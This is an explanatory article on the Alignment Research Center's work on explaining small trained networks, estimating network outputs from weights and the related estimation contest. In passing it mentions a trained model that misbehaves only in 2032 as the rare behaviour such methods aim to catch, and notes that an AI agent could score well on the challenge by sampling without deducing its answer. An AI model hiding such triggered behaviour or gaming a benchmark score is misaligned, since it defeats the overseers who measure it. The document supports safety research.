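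*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former critic who had worked at ARC for about three months, interprets an explanation as treating the circuit as a random member of a restricted class in which the surprising behaviour is much more likely. The first term of the score then measures how severe the restriction is, which depends on the reference class one starts from. If the gates could also have been XORs, the full explanation would take about 32 bits instead of 23, even though the circuit would be the same. The selection needed to produce the pattern would rise by the same amount, so changing the reference class doesn't affect the stopping rule as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one.

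ARC called the choice of reference class an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. It was preparing a paper on the subject in 2024 but said that "the core issue remains unresolved". It also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones that don't correspond to a precise set of probabilities.

A more awkward difficulty is that the four scores treat the 256 outputs as separate events, but the same gates produce all of them. We can work out how often a random circuit of this shape always outputs TRUE. Two matching wires cover each other if, for every input, at least one of them is TRUE. Half of the pairs entering the first gates do. If two matching gates are both ORs, their outputs cover each other when at least one of the incoming pairs does. If one is an AND and the other an OR, both incoming pairs must. If both are ANDs, their outputs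 never cover each other. The share of covering pairs is therefore 5/16 after the first layer of gates, 18 per cent after the second and 10 per cent after the third. The last gate must also be an OR, which halves the share, so about one circuit in twenty always outputs TRUE, a surprise of only 4.3 bits.

That calculation uses only the circuit's shape. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) scores trained networks, it adds no bits for steps that don't depend on the parameters. By the same rule, the explanation "one circuit in twenty does this" totals 4.3 bits. That is lower than the total for the symmetry explanation and passes the test for full understanding, even though someone could offer it without looking at a single gate. ARC would presumably want to exclude it, but the formula alone doesn't. ARC has acknowledged in general terms that much of its surprise accounting is still ambiguous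 or informal.

### What a person gains from the symmetry

Noticing the last OR removes 149 bits, the largest drop in the table, but it is the least interesting observation because it explains nothing about why the circuit never outputs FALSE. Noticing the pattern of NOTs removes almost no bits, even though it brings a person much closer to the explanation.

Surprise in the everyday sense may follow a different pattern. *Surprising findings* (Foster and Keane, 2015) suggests that some events surprise people more because they are harder to explain. If so, a person should remain surprised by the circuit until they see the symmetry.

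A large number of bits also doesn't show that something needs explaining. If the outputs were coin tosses, any other list of 256 results would have been as unlikely as 256 TRUEs, but most of those lists wouldn't seem odd to anyone. Philosophers have not settled why some unlikely results need explaining and others don't. *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation* (2019) argues against two proposed accounts and leaves open whether an adequate one exists. ARC can avoid this question for trained networks because training selects them for low loss, and ARC wants to explain that low loss.

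Understanding also involves being able to draw conclusions. Petkov (2021), in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding*, reports that philosophers now agree that this is at least one core component. Anyone who has seen the symmetry can tell that changing the last OR to an AND would make the circuit always output FALSE, and that the same construction would work with a thousand inputs. A program that ticked off the 23 features would get the same score without being able to infer either. ARC seems not to have published a reply to this objection. The objection matters less to ARC than to most researchers, because ARC wants explanations for an algorithm to use, but it means that full understanding in ARC's sense does not measure what the person has gained.

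### Counting the optimisation in a trained network

Nobody has a construction record like Hilton's for a trained network. One could instead measure the optimisation by how rarely random parameters do as well, but this can give a very different answer. The circuit contains 23 bits of selection if measured by how it was built, but 4.3 if measured by how rare its behaviour is. By the second measure, the De Morgan explanation would fall short of full understanding even though it is a complete proof.

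The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead uses the number of bits needed to store the parameters as an upper bound on the selection. For the circuit, that bound is 45 bits. It correctly rules out the explanation that scores 107, but an explanation that scored 40 would pass, even with 17 bits more than necessary. The bound can therefore show that an explanation is inadequate but not that it is complete. For its trained network of ten parameters, ARC judges that the surprise "plausibly matches" the optimisation, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding. ARC now concentrates on matching the accuracy of sampling, a test that avoids this problem.

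## Finding the second-largest number: full understanding up to 32 parameters

Larger versions of the ten-parameter network do the same task on longer lists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released them in January 2026 as part of *AlgZoo*, which contains four families of networks, one for each of four simple tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number, and has published analyses of three networks in it, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters.

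All three are recurrent networks. Let *h* stand for the list of activations, which all start at 0. When a number *x* arrives, the network updates them by this rule:

new *h* = ReLU(*R* × *h* + *v* × *x*)

*R* is a square grid of parameters that sets how much each neuron's old value contributes to each neuron's new value. The list *v* sets how strongly the new number affects each neuron. After the last number, another grid, *S*, turns the activations into a score for each position:

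scores = *S* × *h*

With 16 neurons and ten inputs, *R* has 256 parameters, *v* has 16 and *S* has 160, for a total of 432. ARC tests the networks on random numbers from a bell curve centred on 0. It also used what it learned from each trained network to build a better one by hand.

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the handmade network |
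|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

### Ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) begins its analysis of the ten-parameter network by rescaling it. Doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the scores unchanged, so ARC can set the two entries of *v* to +1 and −1.

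After the first number, only one of the two neurons can be active (above 0), and which one depends on whether the number is positive or negative. After the second number, either neuron may be active alone, or both may be, which makes six cases in total. Within each case no ReLU switches on or off, so the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. The network is therefore piecewise linear. If the two inputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, each case covers a wedge with its tip at the origin.

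In every wedge, the second position's score minus the first position's score equals

*p* × (first number) − *q* × (second number)

where *p* and *q* are positive constants that differ from wedge to wedge. The result should be positive when the first number is larger, because the second number is then the second-largest. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line where the two numbers are equal. In those, it is enough to check which of *p* and *q* is larger to show that the network is always right.

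The other two wedges contain the line. The network is right everywhere in them only if *p* and *q* are equal, and training brought them to within about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly from the true one, and the network is wrong in the two slivers between them, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Random inputs of this kind are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000.

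This took a handful of operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well, because fewer runs would contain hardly any mistakes.

ARC's score for the explanation is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of the four entries in *R* is larger or smaller than 1 takes 14 bits. Comparing *p* with *q* in the four easy wedges takes another 4. The two matches to one part in 2,048 take 11 bits each. The calculation was almost exact, so almost no surprise remains.

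More than half of the total comes from the two near-matches, and ARC thinks training probably had to produce them, since the network would make many more mistakes without them. The count is still rough. Swapping the two neurons reverses some of the signs without changing the network's behaviour, so at least one of the 40 bits records an arbitrary choice rather than something training selected.

### Thirty-two parameters

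With three inputs, the pieces are regions of three-dimensional space. The four neurons can switch on and off as the numbers arrive in ways that produce up to 110 regions, compared with six for the smaller network. Checking each region would add computation and bits, and ARC would not have considered such an explanation adequate.

It looked instead for approximate symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves the result the same, such as exchanging two parts of a network. If a network has one, a single calculation can cover several regions. Trained networks are rarely exactly symmetric, so each such shortcut introduces an error.

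ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. It found that it could roughly match sampling. This is difficult even for such a small network, because running the network on a thousand random lists already gives its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC added noise to the parameters and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions, much as Gabriel Wu had done with his damaged transformers.

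ARC says that it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of this network, but that this is less clear than for the smaller one. The handmade version is perhaps more persuasive to a human reader. It makes about one mistake in 10,000 lists, whereas the trained network makes about one in 67, so its designer must have understood a good deal about what the trained network was doing imperfectly.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

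The largest of the three networks takes ten numbers as input and has 16 neurons. It has far too many regions to check one by one, even using symmetries, so ARC tried a more traditional method, working out what individual neurons compute.

The neurons have numbers. Numbers 2 and 4 take almost no input from any others, so a researcher can study them as a separate machine. After rescaling, they approximately follow these rules, in which *N*₂ and *N*₄ on the right are the old values:

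new *N*₂ = ReLU(*N*₂ + *N*₄)

new *N*₄ = ReLU(*x* − *N*₂ − *N*₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest one beats it, and their sum is the running maximum. (If every number so far is negative, the sum is 0.)

Neurons 6 and 7 use these two:

new *N*₆ = ReLU(*N*₂ − *x*)

new *N*₇ = ReLU(*N*₂ + *N*₄ − *x*)

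Neuron 7 therefore holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, except that its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. The table shows the values of the four neurons as they process the list 3, 1, 5, 2, assuming the rules are exact.

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
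| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 6 leaves out the 5 and computes how far the 2 is below the maximum of the remaining numbers. The difference is 1, so that maximum is 3, the second-largest number in the list. ARC calls this kind of maximum a leave-one-out maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

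Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number two places before the latest. ARC continued this pattern to build by hand a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to find the right position 99 per cent of the time. It needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has.

### What is missing

At this point a researcher could say that the network works because it compares maxima with different numbers left out. This explanation is informative, is probably true of part of the network, and led to a working design. But it doesn't show that the trained network is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 90 or 99, and ARC gives three reasons why it could not derive that figure from the explanation.

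The five neurons described above have simple rules because most of their connections are close to zero. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected, so a researcher can't isolate a few of them and read the rule from their parameters.

The handmade network also doesn't explain the trained one. For most of the trained network's neurons, ARC has found no counterpart in the handmade version. Both networks can do the task, but that is weak evidence that they do it the same way, since the clock and pizza networks both do addition by different methods.

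The rules for the five neurons are approximate, and ARC did not work out how much the approximations matter. The errors are more significant for the more complex neurons, which build on the simpler ones.

The handmade network's accuracy could serve as an estimate of the trained network's. That estimate would be 3.7 percentage points too high, which makes it about as accurate as one from running the trained network on 30 random lists, though the understanding behind it is more useful to a person than those 30 runs.

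This is the clearest case so far of someone understanding an idea without having a procedure. Each step relied on a researcher noticing something, such as two neurons that differed from the rest or a pattern that could continue. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the symmetries and region-by-region checks ARC used on the smaller networks. It also expects that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the combined analysis.

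By a different standard, the researcher might already be close to success. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) was a public puzzle about a transformer with 9,600 parameters that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. The organisers asked for a clear notebook, with well-labelled plots, that walks a reader through the algorithm. Notes on leave-one-out maxima would be a good start on such a notebook, but they do not yet provide an estimate.

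### The challenge and the attempts on it

ARC has set an open challenge to design a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and matches random sampling in average squared error for the same amount of computation. ARC suggests testing a method on versions of the network with enough noise to change the accuracy significantly. It also provides five more networks of the same design, and a good method should work on those too.

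Sampling is hard to match here because the network needs so little compute. One list takes about 2,600 multiplications. A thousand lists take 2.6 million, which a laptop can do in an instant, and are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to be as accurate with the same amount of compute. ARC says it would consider this a major research breakthrough, for this network or for most of the larger ones in *AlgZoo*.

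Nobody seems to have published a solution. Two readers made some progress in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula for the signals they receive from the previous step. The formula uses only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation, or closer to 95 per cent for some subsets. This agrees well with ARC's description, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the second-largest number so far if the largest was omitted, and the largest otherwise.

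The same reader listed what the formula left out. They could only partly explain how the parameters produce the pattern, had not examined ten other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

The other reader, Martin Keane, had an answer to that last question. He found that the activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, turning through an angle at each step, and that the final grid of parameters converts the angle into a position. The spiral is a little like the circles in the addition networks. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any of the 16 neurons greatly reduced accuracy, so the network evidently uses all of them.

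Keane also set all but the two largest numbers in each list to 0, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The other eight numbers must therefore somehow cause the mistakes.

Another participant asked Keane whether he could turn his account into an estimate of the network's accuracy, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the patterns from the parameters instead of observing them while the network ran. Keane then worked out which neurons switch off at each step. This let him combine the remaining steps into one linear calculation for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, which is a manageable number. He wasn't sure he had followed the brief.

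His calculation takes only the two largest numbers as input. His experiment showed that the network makes almost no mistakes on such inputs, so an estimate based on the calculation would be close to 100 per cent. To get 95.3 per cent, someone would have to include the other eight numbers and calculate how often they change the order of the scores. The presumption of independence may be useful here, but nobody seems to have tried it.

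### Could an AI system do it?

There seems to be no published attempt by an AI system either, although the challenge looks well suited to one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on a different open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. They report that their agents outperform human researchers. The *AlgZoo* challenge also has a numerical score, so an agent could test thousands of ideas without waiting for a person to judge them.

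The score doesn't measure whether a method is mechanistic. An agent could score well by running the network on random lists, or by fitting a formula to the measured accuracy of many noisy networks. Someone would still have to read the winning program and judge whether it deduces its answer from the parameters.

Programs can already explain some small recurrent networks in another sense. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a program that takes a trained recurrent network and tries to write out its algorithm as Python code. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62.

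A computer can run this exact procedure, and a person can read its output. But it converts the network into a finite-state machine, which suits tasks on whole numbers better than networks whose activations vary continuously. The code also describes a method for doing the task. If a network is wrong on one list in 21, a correct program for finding the second-largest number would leave out the network's errors, which ARC wants to estimate.

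### Whether tiny networks are a useful guide

A network with fewer parameters may not be easier to understand. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, challenged others to recover the secret rules he had used to label the training data of two networks. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, two researchers found the rule behind the first, an image network. For the second, a small transformer, they could not write the rule as a short program, but they argued convincingly that finding such a program wasn't practical. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

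A small network may be hard to understand because it is small. With only 16 neurons for ten numbers, each neuron may have had to serve several functions, which would fit Keane's finding that nearly every neuron matters. A larger network has room to spread its functions across more neurons.

*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports on an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With better tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that it can't be compared directly with the old 1.7 per cent. If Cammarata is right, researchers who learn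 to untangle 16 crowded neurons may not need that skill to understand large models.

*AlgZoo* does not seem to have drawn published criticism, but the history of the field gives another reason for doubt. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers found readable features in an artificially simple network with 512 neurons, inspired great hopes, and raised tens of millions of dollars. The same strategies then failed on real language models.

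ARC claims that a method for fully understanding large networks should be able to handle its small ones first, but not that a method that works on the small ones will work on large ones. It thinks small networks have been neglected partly because people are confused about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. ARC also thinks the release would serve its purpose even if it only helped people appreciate how hard the problem is.

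The small networks are more convincing as a test than as practice for larger ones. Cammarata's results, even if they hold up, concern what single neurons mean. In the 432-parameter network, several neurons have clear meanings, but those meanings aren't enough to derive the network's accuracy. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock and is now at Google DeepMind, has a similar worry about the large models. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even where researchers understand some of what a neuron does.

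The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods may also work better on large networks than on small ones. In a layer with thousands of neurons, many small effects average out and become predictable, but 16 neurons are too few for much averaging. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an ARC paper, presents estimates that beat sampling when the layers are wide. Failure on a narrow network therefore would not show that the methods fail on wide ones.

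It also would not refute ARC's central conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states that a mechanistic method should match any other estimation method, provided that it has the training trajectory (a record of how the parameters changed) or some other account of how the parameters were selected. People who attempt the challenge have mostly studied the finished parameters without any such account.

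## Random networks: estimating behaviour from the weights

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. The principle defines exactly how well a mechanistic method must perform and what help it may receive. Before then, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates but had no benchmark for judging whether one was good enough.

### The principle in symbols

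Let *M*(θ, *x*) be the output of a network with parameters θ on a random input *x*. For example, the output might be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Let μ(θ) be the average output over all inputs, and σ²(θ) the variance. The task is to estimate μ(θ).

An estimator *G* takes the parameters, a piece of advice π and a tolerance ε, and returns a number. ARC's first attempt at the principle was that every network design has an estimator *G*, and every setting of the parameters has some advice π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that three conditions hold for every tolerance:

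running time of *G* ≤ constant × (running time of *M*) / ε²

(*G*(θ, π, ε) − μ(θ))² ≤ ε² × σ²(θ)

*G* is mechanistic

The two formulas come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run and gives an expected squared error of ε² × σ²(θ). A tolerance ε of 0.01 means 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the other half, the variance of its output is 0.25, so sampling is typically off by about half a percentage point. *G* has to be at least as accurate in roughly the same time, but by deduction from the network's structure.

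The same estimator must work for every network of a given design, so any information about a particular network has to come from its parameters or from the advice.

### Advice that contains the answer

The first attempt fails because the advice can contain μ(θ) itself. The estimator would then output the right number immediately, without any explanation of the network.

ARC's repair rests on the idea that someone who understands a network can answer many questions about it. The network now takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. For example, *c* could be the opening of a document and *x* the rest. The estimator has to estimate μ(θ, *c*), the average output over *x* for one particular context, and the advice has to be ready before anyone picks the context at random. The condition on the error becomes:

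average over *c* of (*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(θ, *c*))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of σ²(θ, *c*)

A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. That is far too many for the advice to list an answer for each, so it has to contain something more general.

ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts because accuracy on every context would be too much to demand. A context could be a program that the network runs, so an estimator that was accurate on every context would have to handle even the programs whose behaviour is hardest to predict. It would have to do this without advice about the particular program, because the advice can't depend on the context.

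The repaired principle is still only a claim that good advice exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires an explaining algorithm to find that advice in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm receives the same random bits as the training algorithm, and the error condition averages over those bits as well as over contexts.

In this version, the estimator may have to use advice it can't check. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Nothing in the network's structure explains the high average, but an algorithm that tracked the search can record that the network was a lucky pick. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable because the guarantee covers the accuracy of the final estimate. People can still compare the estimate with a measurement, at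 least for behaviours common enough to measure.

### Why structure might be enough

Suppose a logic circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the possible input combinations, while a simple calculation that treats its gates as independent gives 50 per cent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference is too large to be chance, so ARC expects some structure in the circuit to account for it.

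For example, several gates may share an input. The circuit (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃) outputs 1 for an eighth of input combinations, because all three values must be 1. Assuming independence between the two halves counts *x*₂ twice and gives an estimate of a sixteenth. Advice identifying the shared input would correct the estimate without any runs of the circuit.

Another is that only the first ten inputs matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1, with no deeper explanation. The advice should record which inputs matter, and the estimator should check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it should assume that half of the rest give 1. Its error would then be somewhat smaller than sampling's but of the same order, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

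The principle has some surprising consequences when applied widely. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that it would be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

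Sampling meets the conditions on time and expected error, so the principle would be true but uninteresting if *G* did not have to be mechanistic. But the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts to guide their work.

They illustrate it with a more extreme version of Winer's example about prime factors. Suppose the advice gives a reason to expect an average output of 0 and nothing else. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling would estimate the average as about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits in each input. If *n* is 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

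ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for this. The estimator may return 1 only after receiving that explanation. This rule makes sense as a way to force people to state the explanation, though nobody would want to use the estimator without it.

ARC also offers a rule of thumb that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, though ARC says this is not entirely correct. (Pseudorandom numbers look random but come from a fixed calculation.) Running the network is allowed, as in the circuit where the estimator checks combinations of ten inputs, but there must be a structural reason for any conclusions about inputs that were not checked.

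### Carrying a summary through the layers

Networks with random parameters are the easiest place to start because they contain no learned structure for advice to describe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, because training begins with random parameters. For these networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which calculates a summary of each layer's activations from a summary of the previous layer's, without running the network.

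For example, suppose the input *x* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer has two neurons, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*). The next layer computes *z* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the output is ReLU(*z*). We want the output's mean.

Each of the two neurons has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so *z* has a mean of 0. If the neurons were independent, their variances would add and *z* would have a variance of 0.682. For a bell curve centred on 0, the mean of the ReLU is 0.399 times the square root of the variance, which gives an estimate of 0.329.

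However, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never positive at the same time, so when one is above its mean, the other tends to be below its own. Their covariance is −0.159. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, so the variance of *z* is 0.682 + 0.318 = 1. The estimate becomes 0.399, which is exactly right because *z* always equals *x*.

If the minus sign in *z* becomes a plus, means and covariances are no longer enough. *z* is then the absolute value of *x*. It is never negative, so the ReLU does not change it, and the true mean of the output is 0.798. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as *z* would be negative 9 per cent of the time. Treating *z* as that bell curve ignores how lopsided *z* is, so it gives an estimate of 0.824, about 3 per cent too high.

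Cumulants are summary statistics, and a list of them can be extended to include such facts. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and relations among three activations that can't be seen by looking at pairs. For a bell curve, every cumulant from the third order up is zero. Leaving a cumulant off the list means presuming it is zero, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of activations.

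A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones. The method therefore has to stop at some order, which ARC calls *K*.

Multiplying the activations by weights is easy, because the new cumulants are weighted sums of the old ones. The ReLU is harder, so the method replaces it with a polynomial that fits it well over the activation's usual range, then calculates how that polynomial changes the cumulants. Versions of this idea for means and variances date back to at least 1999, and versions for covariances came later.

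ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but the method became competitive only with details worked out since then. The most important is a more careful calculation of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as a neuron's variance. These need more care because, in a wide random network, they are much larger than cumulants linking different neurons. When ARC's researchers removed this refinement and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

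### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports the method's performance on networks with layers of *n* neurons, where the weights and inputs are drawn at random from bell curves. The algorithm uses one particular network's weights to estimate its mean outputs. Theorists of random networks more often average over all possible weights, but here that average would be 0, because each final-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive.

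The paper proves that the best version of the method needs time of order *n*/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Sampling needs time of order *n*²/ε², which is *n* times as long. Ignoring constant factors, tracking means and covariances in a network of width 256 takes about as long as running the network 256 times and is about as accurate as sampling with 65,536 runs.

The proof requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows. The target accuracy must be at least roughly what sampling would achieve with *n*² runs, but ε must not shrink faster than every power of 1/*n*. The proof covers only networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. ARC's researchers expect that they could extend it to most other activation functions, and they used ReLUs in their main experiments.

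The experiments suggest that the advantage holds at ordinary widths. To find the true means, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold.

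Width helps because a sum of contributions from many neurons tends towards a bell curve, so the higher-order cumulants matter less. Depth works against this because small departures from the bell curve can build up from layer to layer. With eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when the researchers included fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. They don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the target accuracy is very high.

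In practice, the method is also often slower than sampling, even when it needs far fewer operations. Most of its operations are matrix multiplications, which computers do quickly, but the few other operations take up most of the running time. The Alignment Research Center says it made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware. The operation count is therefore a fair measure of the idea, but the method's practical advantage is unproven.

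### Rare outputs

The results for rare outputs matter more for ARC's purpose. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability that the value exceeds 3, which can be very small.

Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, an event rarer than one in 5,695 usually doesn't appear, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, at around one in 570,000. It beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

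This is the best evidence so far that reading the weights can reveal something that testing would miss. But the network in the experiment is random and has learned nothing, so the rare event is just an unusually large value of a random sum. A trained model that misbehaves only in 2032 would do so because of something it had learned.

The researchers also used the estimates in place of samples to train a network. A student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student becomes less random.

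### Other random problems

ARC has tested the same approach on problems simpler than networks. One is to estimate how often a random point in a high-dimensional space lies on the positive side of all of several random directions. This is the chance that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. The algorithm processes one direction at a time, and after each step it approximates the result so far with a simpler polynomial to keep the calculation manageable.

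The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that this roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors, and that the same is true of its methods for counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. The mechanistic method is still further behind for the permanents of random grids of 0s and 1s.

ARC had hoped that mechanistic methods could always do slightly better than match sampling. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite "cumulative squared error", which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. Sampling's total is infinite, presumably because its squared error after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that several estimators do achieve a finite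 total, including one for random logic puzzles. But the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which doesn't include the extra speedup.

### A contest at 32 layers

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these methods. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged contestants to use language models. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to "avoid black-box sampling entirely".

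As AIcrowd described the task, each entry is a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates the mean activation of every neuron. Its score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget the program uses, and lower scores are better. The share has a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute.

The warm-up networks had 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the number of layers to 32 and set the budget at 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. ARC's conjectured formula for the error uses the ratio of depth to width, which is 1/8 for the 32-layer networks but was only 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation did so well.

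Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

### Better places to test

Several strong entries replaced random test inputs with a carefully designed set. For example, the average of *x*⁴ over a circle of radius 1, where *x* is the horizontal coordinate, is 3/8. Averaging over the six corners of a regular hexagon inscribed in the circle also gives exactly 3/8, and these six points give the exact average for every polynomial up to the fifth degree. Six random points would usually give a noticeably different average.

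A space of 256 dimensions needs many more points to do the same. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the contestant skibidi toilet (2026), uses 66,048 directions, each paired with its opposite. Directions are enough because the networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. The contestant found that polynomials up to the fifth degree account for about 36 per cent of the variation in a network's outputs. The design removes the error from that part, so the remaining error comes only from the other 64 per cent.

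Besides using the points, the entry calculated some properties of the first two layers exactly from the weights, skipped most of the computation for rarely active neurons, and multiplied matrices by a method that needs fewer operations. The contestant reported using about 41 per cent of the budget.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model. Among them are an entry by qi_zhang5, which spread its samples more evenly than random ones, and a mechanistic one by Team Puffi. The table compares their public scores with those of two designed sets of points. All the scores come from write-ups rather than from an official ranking.

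| Method | Contestant | Score (in units of 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Team Puffi | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling | Reference figure | 6.5 |
| Fixed points | skye_nygaard | 1.55 |
| Evenly spread samples | qi_zhang5 | 1.46 |
| Designed points, randomly rotated | skibidi toilet | 0.86 |

In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the fourth contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), described a "static, network-independent" set of points and reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

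Team Puffi's entry shows that the mechanistic methods could improve, but also how far behind they were. It tracked cumulants up to the third order and compressed the fourth-order ones into at most four patterns per layer. According to the survey, this had about half the error of full fourth-order propagation and used roughly 1/200 of the computation. Its error was still 7.94 times that of the designed points on the same networks.

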